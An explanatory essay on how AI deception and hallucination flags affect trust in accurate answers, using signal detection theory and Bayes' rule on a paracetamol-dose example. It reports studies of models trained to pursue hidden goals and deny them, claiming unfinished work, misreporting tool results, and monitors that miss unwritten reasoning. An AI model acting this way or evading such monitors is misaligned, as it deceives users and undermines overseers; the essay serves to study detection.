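# Do warnings about AI deception and error lower trust in accurate answers?

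## What is a deception flag, and whose trust is at stake?

A deception flag is a mark on a single answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, warning the reader that the answer may be false or deceptive. Software called a detector places the flag, and it sometimes flags accurate answers by mistake. Designers add flags to lower belief in false or deceptive answers. The effect of flags on belief in accurate answers, and on the people who read or check those answers, is less clear.

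Suppose a woman with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) she can safely take in a day. The chatbot correctly replies that the usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. A detector running alongside the chatbot scores the reply as suspicious, and the label "possibly deceptive" appears under the text. She does not know the right dose, so she cannot tell from the screen whether the answer or the label is wrong.

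The label is a flag because it is attached to this answer and would be missing from others, whereas a general warning appears whatever the answer says. Zhou, Tu and colleagues note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) that chatbot products commonly carry brief warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". That warning doesn't help the woman judge whether her dose is correct, because it would also appear under a wrong one. A flag does give information about the answer, provided the detector performs better than chance.

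### Hallucination and deception

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The word implies no intent to mislead. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

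Deception is output that causes or maintains a belief the model represents as false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a similar definition from psychology and adds that the attempt must be deliberate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are stricter still. They want detectors to catch strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they distinguish this from being wrong or hallucinating. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception much more broadly, as any output that systematically produces false beliefs, which includes hallucination.

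Shi and colleagues have good reason to group these behaviors, because the reader often cannot tell them apart. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The user would see the same sentence whether the model lacked the facts and filled the gap with something likely-sounding, saw mixed evidence but agreed with her because its training rewarded agreement, or had an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping her engaged. Still, the narrower definition is more useful for thinking about trust, because "deceptive" suggests a motive. If a model misleads on purpose, its user has a reason to doubt everything else it has told her, but a model that was merely wrong about one dose may well be right about the next question.

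An accurate answer can also be dishonest, so it may deserve its flag. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) build detectors for "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements the model believes to be false. They treat a model as believing something when, for instance, the conversation contains clear evidence for it, or when the model states it once the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise. They point out that a knowing falsehood, defined this way, can be objectively true. If the chatbot's training had left it with a mistaken limit of 3 grams, and it said 4 to please the user, the flag would be correct even though the dose was accurate, because the chatbot believed its answer was false.

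Suppose instead that the woman had mentioned a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and the chatbot internally represented the combination as risky but didn't mention the risk. Its reply would deceive her even though every word was true. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect misleading truths of this sort. In the plain version of the story, the dose is right, the chatbot has no contrary figure and leaves out no such risk, and the detector has made a mistake.

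### Four outcomes

A detector that either flags an answer or doesn't flag it can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The results below are for an invented detector that checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad (false or deceptive) and 900 are good.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | Hit: 80 | Miss: 20 |
| Good answer | False alarm: 45 | Correct silence: 855 |

The hit rate is the share of bad answers that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are on bad answers, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than one flag in three is wrong in this example, though a reader could easily take a 5% false-alarm rate to mean that only one in twenty is. The share of wrong flags changes with the base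 rate, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

Much research on misinformation uses "hit" and "false alarm" the opposite way from work on detectors. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, for example, true information counts as the signal, so a "hit" is a true item that a person accepts and a "false alarm" is a false item that a person believes. Anyone comparing the two fields has to swap the labels.

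### Doubt without better judgment

People also sort answers into true and false, and the same theory, signal detection theory, describes how well they do it. The theory began in the study of perception, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. It separates two things that a count of errors combines. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart true and false items look to the person. The response criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the person needs before calling something false. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models an overseer's choice to accept or reject an AI's work and describes the criterion as where the overseer draws the line.

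Suppose a reader believes 80% of the true answers she sees and 30% of the false ones before a warning, then 70% and 20% after it. Her discernment, the gap between her belief in true answers and her belief in false ones, is 50 percentage points both before and after the warning. Someone who looked only at the false answers would miss this and call the warning a success.

The formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

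d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Let a hit be a false answer that the reader rejects and a false alarm a true answer that she rejects. The warning moves H from 0.70 to 0.80 and FA from 0.20 to 0.30. Sensitivity is about 1.37 both times. The criterion falls from 0.16 to −0.16, which means that she now needs less evidence before she calls an answer false. She has become more suspicious and no more perceptive. Had the warning cut belief in false answers to 10% and left belief in true ones at 80%, d′ would have risen to about 2.12.

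Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argue that researchers should test every intervention on true items as well as false ones. The ideal intervention lowers belief in false information without changing belief in true information. People may accept falsehoods because they cannot tell them from truths, or because they accept claims too readily, whether true or false, and the two problems need different remedies. Gawronski and colleagues add a third cause, a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit what a person already believes.

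The result can depend on the measure. The percentage gap and d′ agree in the example, but if belief fell from 95% and 45% to 85% and 35%, the gap would again stay at 50 points while d′ dropped from 1.77 to 1.42. Average ratings are even less reliable. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled raters who use a seven-point scale and are all equally good at telling true news from fake. The gap between the average ratings for true and fake items was about 1.0 when the raters spread their answers across the scale, and about 2.2 when they mostly chose the two ends. If a study reports only such gaps, a change in how people use the scale can therefore look like a change in judgment.

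### The answer, the AI system and the detector

The woman with the headache can trust or distrust this answer, the chatbot and the detector, so "trust in AI" is too vague to describe her attitude. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) takes a widely used definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, in which trust is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers can ask about trust in different things separately. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), for instance, uses separate ratings for a human advisor, an AI assistant and the two working as a team.

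If the false alarm lowers her trust only in that answer, she may take less paracetamol than would help or spend ten minutes phoning a pharmacist, but the harm is limited to that one question. If it lowers her trust in the chatbot, she will also doubt its later, unflagged answers and may stop asking it about medicines altogether. How much she loses then depends on how good the chatbot is and what she consults instead. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how narrowly trust attaches to its object, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains it as the granularity of trust. For a user with very specific trust, the flag would lower trust in this dose but not in the chatbot's advice on train times.

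Trust in the detector works differently, because a wrong flag can lower it only if she learns that the flag was wrong. If the pharmacist confirms the 4 grams, her belief in the answer recovers, and perhaps her opinion of the chatbot does too. But she then has a reason to ignore the next flag, which may be on a dangerous answer. If she never checks, she goes on trusting the detector and doubting an accurate answer.

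Lower trust is not always harmful. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, use Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. Trust above the system's reliability is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. A user who believed every answer from a chatbot with a 10% error rate would be better off with some doubt. A false alarm is harmful because it casts doubt on an accurate answer.

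### What people feel and what they do

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the two can differ, since someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. The woman might rate her trust in the flagged reply two out of seven and follow it anyway because the pharmacy is shut. The flag would then have a large effect on her survey answer but none on what she swallowed.

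Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved the person's own answer. People can also check the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, which takes time but may leave the final decision as good as before.

These definitions judge people by outcomes, which can be unfair. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu use Fok and Weld's distinction between judging the outcome and judging the strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Similarly, someone who disregards a flagged answer because most flags are correct is following a reasonable rule, but an outcome-based study will record under-reliance whenever the answer was accurate.

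### Users and overseers

The woman is a user because she needs the answer for a purpose of her own. An overseer's job is to check AI outputs and act on flags. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring what it does and intervening when necessary. In its hospital example, radiologists use an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, while a senior radiologist audits the resulting diagnoses. One person can fill both roles, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on her own patient. Oversight can also be more ordinary work, as in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), where tutors review students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

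With the invented detector above, a user who receives ten good answers has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. She may see only one flag in a month, on an answer she needs, and have no others to compare it with. An overseer who reviews all 1,000 answers sees 125 flags, 45 of them wrong. If he learns how each case turned out, he can estimate the detector's precision fairly well, but he may also grow tired of the flags. His mistakes affect more people than hers do, because others depend on what he lets through or blocks.

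### How doubt travels

Warnings can lower belief in accurate answers in two main ways. A false alarm puts the warning on an accurate answer itself. Doubt can also spread to unmarked answers, either from a flag on another answer or from a general warning about all of them. A general warning doesn't single out any answer, so if it lowers belief in accurate answers, it does so through doubt about the source as a whole. Psychologists use the term "tainted truth effect" for a drop in belief in accurate information, or in memory of it, after a warning about the information or its source.

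Readers who see flags on some answers may also conclude that the rest have passed a check, and believe them more than they would if there were no flags. This is called the implied truth effect. Some of that extra belief is justified, since only 20 of the 875 unflagged answers in the example are bad, but the effect also leads readers to believe those 20 more.

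## How often do detectors flag accurate answers?

The invented detector flagged 5% of good answers. In published tests, real detectors mostly flagged between 1% and 10%, but the researchers usually set that rate in advance and then measured how many bad answers the detector caught. "Good" means accurate in hallucination tests but honest in deception tests, and an honest answer can be wrong. A deception detector with a 3% false-alarm rate flags 3% of honest answers, but it may flag more or less than 3% of accurate ones.

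### From an answer to a score

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared several ways of catching fabricated names, dates and citations. One of them, semantic entropy, relies on the tendency of a guessing model to change its answer from one attempt to the next. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form,

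entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a chatbot answers the paracetamol question ten times, saying 4 grams nine times and 3 grams once. The entropy is about 0.33. If it says 4 grams four times, 3 grams three times and 2 grams three times, the entropy is about 1.09. Kalai's three wrong birthdays in three attempts would score 1.10, the most that three answers can score.

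A high score means the model is uncertain, and uncertain answers are sometimes correct. In the second case, the woman could easily see a flag on one of the four correct answers. But a model that has firmly learned the wrong dose will repeat it every time and score near zero.

A probe works from the model's internal activity instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe takes the list from one layer, h, and computes

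p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are weights learned in training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The training needs labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web and mark names, dates and citations in thousands of answers as supported or unsupported. Their probe scores each token as the model writes it, and a name or date gets the highest score of any token in it. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model.

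Deception probes use the same arithmetic with different examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested the linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained on statements a model processed under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They also trained their own probe, which scores the model's internal activity when it answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a similar question but supply the reply themselves. They score the activity once with "Yes" and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other to remove the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both. Their larger probes, trained on 152,980 transcripts, read several layers and many tokens at once.

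The remaining common approach is to have a second model read the text. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro each conversation, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), but removed the system prompt, where any instruction to lie would appear. They asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the other model had lied. Such a judge can catch a model that writes down its plan to mislead, but it has much less evidence if the model doesn't write the plan down.

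### From a score to a flag

The detector flags an answer when the score crosses a threshold. Cooney and colleagues flagged anything their judge rated 8 or higher, a cut-off they picked by hand. For the probes, they ran the detector on replies to ordinary requests and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. This chosen rate holds only for text that resembles those replies. Even a small error in setting the threshold can greatly change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code that set the threshold, and with the error fixed, the probe caught 73.2%.

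The threshold can also end up in the wrong place when the text changes. Cooney and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on models that they had trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. A randomly chosen lie still scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But with a threshold set on ordinary chat, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged) was only 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50.

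### Measured rates

OpenAI gives figures in the GPT-5 system card, which describes its tests of the model. It used a chain-of-thought monitor, a second model that checks the first model's written reasoning for deception, and tested the monitor on an internal set of conversations.

| Detector and test | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: large probe, denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 3% |
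| Cooney and colleagues: Goldowsky-Dill's linear probe, corrected | 73% | 1% |
| Obeso and colleagues: LoRA probe, Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | 72% | 10% |
| Obeso and colleagues: linear probe, same test | 65% | 10% |
| Obeso and colleagues: semantic entropy, same test | 39% | 10% |
| OpenAI: chain-of-thought monitor, internal conversations | 84% | Not given (precision 81%) |

The result from Hollinsworth and colleagues is impressive because the probes could not have identified the lies from their wording alone. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and the researchers had removed the reasoning. However, the test was cleaner than real use because they kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor also caught and the honest denials that it passed. Results also varied across the eight models. The chance that a lie outscored an honest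 denial was above 90% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of the eight models and found that their own probes performed much worse on them, so Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger probes and more varied training examples probably account for much of the improvement.

The 10% false-alarm rate in the Obeso rows applies to each name, date or citation rather than to each answer. If a detector wrongly marks 10% of correct details, and these false alarms are independent, an answer with 20 correct details has an 88% chance of getting at least one mark. Errors are easier to detect in short answers. On trivia questions, where only one detail counts, the LoRA probe caught 95% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

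Obeso and colleagues also measured how many correct answers their detector would lose. They gave Llama-3.3-70B hard factual questions and made it stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed the threshold. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. If the system had shown flags instead of stopping, it would have flagged about half of its correct answers. For flags shown to users, this figure matters more than the 10%.

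Some of the "hallucinations" in these tests were probably accurate as well. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6% of them but also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged details as hallucinated. The system counted a detail as hallucinated if its web search found too little information to confirm or refute it, so an accurate but obscure fact could be labelled a hallucination.

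About one in five flags from OpenAI's monitor was wrong on the internal test. The system card does not give the base rate for that test, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. On conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. Even if every flag on the newer model had been wrong, the monitor would have wrongly flagged only about one response in fifty.

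### Deceptive is not the same as inaccurate

A low false-alarm rate helps users only if the detector checks what they think it checks. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) provides a rubric that separates deception from error. Under this rubric, a wrong answer alone does not count as deception, and neither does a deceptive plan that the model considers and then rejects. A correct answer normally passes, but the detector should still flag it if there is separate, supported evidence of an attempt to mislead. If the evidence is insufficient, the detector should not flag the answer.

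The paracetamol question shows how much the detectors' targets can differ. The table gives the verdict a perfect detector of each kind would reach.

| What the chatbot does | Fact checker | Probe for knowing falsehoods | Reasoning monitor using the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a limit that is too high because its training left it with the wrong figure | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Gives the correct 4 grams but deliberately leaves out the risk from her cold remedy | No flag | No flag | Flag, if the reasoning shows the intent |
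| Gives the correct 4 grams while representing 3 grams as the limit | No flag | Flag | No flag, unless the reasoning shows an attempt to mislead |

The sincere error is the most dangerous of these for her, and a perfect deception detector would not flag it. Checking sentences one at a time will not catch the omission in the second row, so only a detector that looks for intent might catch it. In the last row, the probe correctly flags deception, but if she takes the flag to mean "this dose is wrong", she moves from a true belief to a false one. A false-alarm rate for deception would not include this error, because the flag itself was correct.

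In everyday use, OpenAI's deception categories could also flag accurate answers. The GPT-5 system card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. One category covers cases where the model decides not to cite sources although its instructions require them, and OpenAI notes that many of those cases had no relevant sources to cite. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking card lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among deceptive behaviours. Developers have good reason to track such behaviour, but a user who saw "possibly deceptive" under an answer would probably doubt its facts, even though they might be correct.

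### Labelling deception

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need cases they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue, with persuasive examples, that researchers don't have them yet.

Role play is the most obvious problem. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a fictional scene, describing the agent's posture and adrenaline, in which the agent assured the President that all was well. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is. If many of the "deceptive" examples in a training set look like this, a detector can score well by recognising fiction, and may then flag a user's harmless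 spy story.

A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it answered that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When it was playing MASK characters, simply asking it to stop almost always worked. A researcher who labelled the Qwen answers as lies would probably be labelling sincere mistakes. Training can also produce a reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice, without any aim of making Alice believe something. Smith and colleagues compare the lowest level of deception to a stick insect's camouflage, which misleads birds although the insect intends nothing.

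Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training models whose hidden beliefs show up in other behaviour. One model learned to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose feminine word endings, and its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. This is decent evidence that the model held the belief. But the researchers kept only training examples in which the belief appeared in the reasoning, which favoured detectors that read reasoning, such as their judge, which scored best with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Smith and colleagues point out that labelling by reasoning alone also marks deception as "honest" if the model never writes it down, so a detector that catches it appears to have raised a false alarm.

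Sometimes even the people who trained a model are unsure whether to label its statements as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally for customers on the free tier. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag its denials. If the model has one hidden goal and lies about it to everybody, the probe missed nearly all the lies to free users.

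### From the benchmark to real use

In the Obeso tests, each dataset has its own threshold, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%. A detector in a real product has to use a threshold set beforehand on conversations about many topics, so its false-alarm rate will be higher on some topics than on others. The share of errors it catches can also vary by topic. Semantic entropy caught 39% of errors in general factual answers but only 26% in medical answers, while the linear probe caught about 65% in both.

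Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did worse on text from larger models, and they suggest that a small detector may lack the knowledge needed to classify an obscure fact as correct. If they are right, the accurate answers most likely to be wrongly flagged include some of the most useful ones, since people often ask a chatbot about things they couldn't find themselves.

Long conversations also cause false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored AI agents through long computing tasks, asking generally whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for produced false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. An overseer who knows what to look for can do this, but a chatbot's users ask about anything, and the detector's designers cannot write a special question for each user.

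Benchmarks also tend to leave out hedged and half-true answers. For their test on politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive) and kept only those below 10 or above 90. The probes separated the two groups very well, but real answers often fall in the middle. Asad and colleagues tested a method that could be especially likely to flag careful answers. They asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct and treated low belief as a sign of deception. On their benchmarks, the method rated a deceptive answer as more suspicious than a non-deceptive one up to 99% of the time when the prompt requested falsehoods and up to 89% of the time when it didn't. But an answer that recommends a dose with an honest estimate of 60% confidence would also look suspicious by this measure, even if the dose is right.

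Detectors that read written reasoning have a different problem, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers have turned towards tools that examine internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates the activity into sentences. One model turns a list of internal numbers into a description, a second model tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The descriptions are easy to read and have helped auditors, but nothing in the training explicitly rewards them for being faithful. A false alarm could therefore come with a plausible explanation,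 which may be harder for an overseer to dismiss than a bare score. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

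## How far should a flag lower belief?

To judge how much to doubt her flagged answer, the woman with the headache needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong as well as the detector's error rates. A flag from a fairly good detector is probably correct if the chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, but it's probably a false alarm if the chatbot gets one in two hundred wrong.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the error rates. In words, the chance that a flagged answer is false equals the share of all answers that are both false and flagged, divided by the share of all answers that carry a flag. In symbols,

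P(false | flag) = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F],

where b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The result is the detector's precision.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false, and a detector that catches 80% of false answers and flags 4% of accurate ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Accurate | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

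Of the 78 flagged answers, 40 (about 51%) are false, so a reader who was 95% confident in each answer should drop to about 49% when she sees a flag. Of the 922 unflagged answers, 912 are accurate, so her confidence in those should rise to about 98.9%. The same inference appears in a formal model of untagged news headlines.

Odds make the calculation quicker. Before the flag, the odds that an answer is false are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 0.80/0.04 = 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 19, or about 51% again. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the flag and, unlike the precision, stays the same when the base rate changes.

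| Base rate | False answers flagged, per 10,000 | Accurate answers flagged, per 10,000 | Precision | Belief in a flagged answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 398 | 9% | 99.5% → 91% |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 51% | 95% → 49% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 320 | 83% | 80% → 17% |

The same label from the same detector should leave a reader fairly confident in the first row and very doubtful in the last.

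A reader's prior knowledge has the same effect as a low base rate. A pharmacist who is 99.9% sure of the 4-gram limit should still be 98% sure after the flag. These figures concern only belief. The woman may sensibly phone to check an answer she thinks is 91% likely to be right, because an overdose would be much worse than an unnecessary phone call.

### Real base rates

For deception, the 0.5% row is probably closer to everyday use than the others. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehavior in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The most common kind of deception was presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicated that it wasn't, at 322 per 100,000 responses. Claiming to have finished incomplete work, hiding uncertainty, and misreporting tool results each appeared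 in between 200 and 260 per 100,000. Another model did the labelling, so these rates contain errors. Even if no response fell into more than one of the four categories, together they would make up only about 1% of responses, and the detector in the example would have a precision of about 17%.

A precision figure from a test set can therefore be badly wrong for real traffic. OpenAI's monitor reached 81% precision on its internal test, and in representative traffic it flagged 2.1% of the newer model's responses. Suppose it still caught 84% of the deceptive responses in that traffic. Its precision would then be 81% only if it flagged about 0.4% of honest responses. If it flagged 1% of them, about 53% of its flags would be right, and if it flagged 2%, about 5% would be.

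Numerical scores have the same problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their training data so that exactly half of the transcripts contained a knowing falsehood. Suppose a probe trained on such data gives an answer a score of 0.9, and that this is the correct probability of deception when half of all answers are deceptive. If only 1% of answers are deceptive, the same evidence implies a probability of about 8%, so a label reading "90% likely to be deceptive" would overstate the probability by a factor of about eleven.

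Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that when break-ins to computer systems are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful detection software can be, and an acceptable rate may be too low to achieve. Tests of AI models as detectors support this. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) asked models to spot manipulative chatbot answers, such as hidden advertising, without telling them which kind of manipulation to look for. The last column applies Bayes' rule at a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for submitted references.

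| Model used as detector | Task | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fabricated references | 48% | 5% | 9.5 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fabricated references | 92% | 16% | 5.7 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fabricated references | 91% | 70% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| o3 | Manipulative answers | 48% | 3% | 16 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Manipulative answers | 98% | 66% | 1.5 | 2.9% |

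Claude Opus 4 caught nearly every manipulative answer, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones, so its flag should barely lower belief in an answer. The flags that deserve the most weight came from the two detectors that missed about half of the bad items. Newer models may do better, though Srivastav and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones. Kim and colleagues did much better by combining their own rule-based checker with a language model. Their best combination caught 99% of fabricated references and flagged 3.7% of real ones, which they treat as an upper limit on performance because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark. Even with those rates, only about 35% of flags would be right if 2% of references were fabricated.

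### Average belief in accurate answers

The 38 accurate answers with flags lose 46 percentage points of belief each, which might suggest that the detector harms trust in accurate answers overall. For a calibrated reader, meaning one who follows Bayes' rule with the correct rates, it does the opposite. Her average belief across all 1,000 answers is

(78 × 0.487 + 922 × 0.989) / 1,000 = 0.95,

exactly where it started. Across the 950 accurate answers it is

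(38 × 0.487 + 912 × 0.989) / 950 ≈ 0.969.

Her average belief in the accurate answers has risen from 95% to about 96.9%, because small gains on many answers outweigh large losses on a few. Her average belief in the 50 false answers has fallen to about 59%.

This happens with any informative flag. Let p be the share of answers that are accurate, and let q(s) be the reader's belief after the signal s, which is either a flag or no flag. By Bayes' rule,

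q(s) = p · P(s | accurate) / P(s), and so P(s | accurate) = P(s) · q(s) / p.

To average over all answers, weight each belief by how often its signal occurs:

Σ P(s) · q(s) = p · Σ P(s | accurate) = p.

To average over the accurate answers only, weight each belief by how often its signal occurs on an accurate answer:

Σ P(s | accurate) · q(s) = Σ P(s) · q(s)² / p = p + Var(q) / p.

The last step holds because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if the reader believes flagged and unflagged answers equally, in which case the flag carries no information. In the example, the variance is about 0.018, which adds 1.9 points to the original 95%.

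Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a stronger version of this result, in which the whole distribution of beliefs shifts upwards when the statement is true. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, traced the original result to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked knew of it. Francetich and Kreps also show that if a reader starts at 95% on a true statement and interprets each new piece of evidence correctly, the chance that her belief ever drops below 50% is at most ln(0.95)/ln(0.5), or about 7.4%. In the example, belief drops below 50% for 4% of accurate answers.

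Hart and Rinott caution that belief can fall for particular kinds of accurate answer even when the average across all accurate answers does not. Suppose 100 of the 950 accurate answers concern obscure subjects, and the detector flags 20 of them but only 18 of the other 850. If a reader knows the overall error rates but not this pattern, her average belief in the accurate obscure answers will fall from 95% to about 89%, even though she reasons correctly from what she knows. A similar pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues tested references to real papers from 2024 and 2025, which were too recent for many models' training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%.

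### Warranted and unwarranted loss

It is therefore rational for a reader to believe a wrongly flagged answer somewhat less. She cannot tell the 38 false alarms from the 40 hits, so if she ignored flags to keep believing the 38 accurate answers, she would also keep believing the 40 inaccurate ones. A drop in participants' belief in accurate statements after a flag does not by itself show that they made a mistake.

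A fall in average belief across all accurate answers, flagged and unflagged, is more suspicious. The proof shows that responding correctly to flags can't cause this fall in a reader who started with the right estimate of the system's accuracy, so something else must have caused it.

A reader may give flags too much weight. If she treats every flag as proof of falsehood and leaves her other beliefs at 95%, her average belief falls to 91.2% for accurate answers and 19% for false ones. Her discernment, the gap between those two averages, is 72 points, compared with 38 for a calibrated reader. But her average belief across all answers is only 87.6%, even though 95% of them are accurate. Overreacting to flags can increase discernment, so discernment needs to be read alongside average belief across all answers.

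She may also have weighed the flags correctly but failed to raise her belief in unflagged answers. Her average belief in accurate answers then falls to about 93%.

Or the warning may have changed her opinion of the chatbot. Suppose she used to believe every answer at 99%, but now thinks only 95% are accurate because a detector has appeared. If she then uses the flags correctly, her average belief in accurate answers drops from 99% to 96.9%. This drop corrects her overtrust if 95% of the chatbot's answers really are accurate, but it is unjustified if 99% are.

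### Erosion

Erosion is loss of belief beyond what the flag warrants. The warranted level can be calculated with Bayes' rule from the detector's true error rates and a realistic starting belief, which is the system's actual accuracy on that kind of question, adjusted for anything the reader knows independently. In the main example, the warranted level is 49%. If a reader's belief in a wrongly flagged answer falls from 95% to 30%, 46 points of the loss are warranted and about 19 are erosion. The pharmacist's warranted level is 98%, so if her belief fell to 49%, the loss would be almost entirely erosion.

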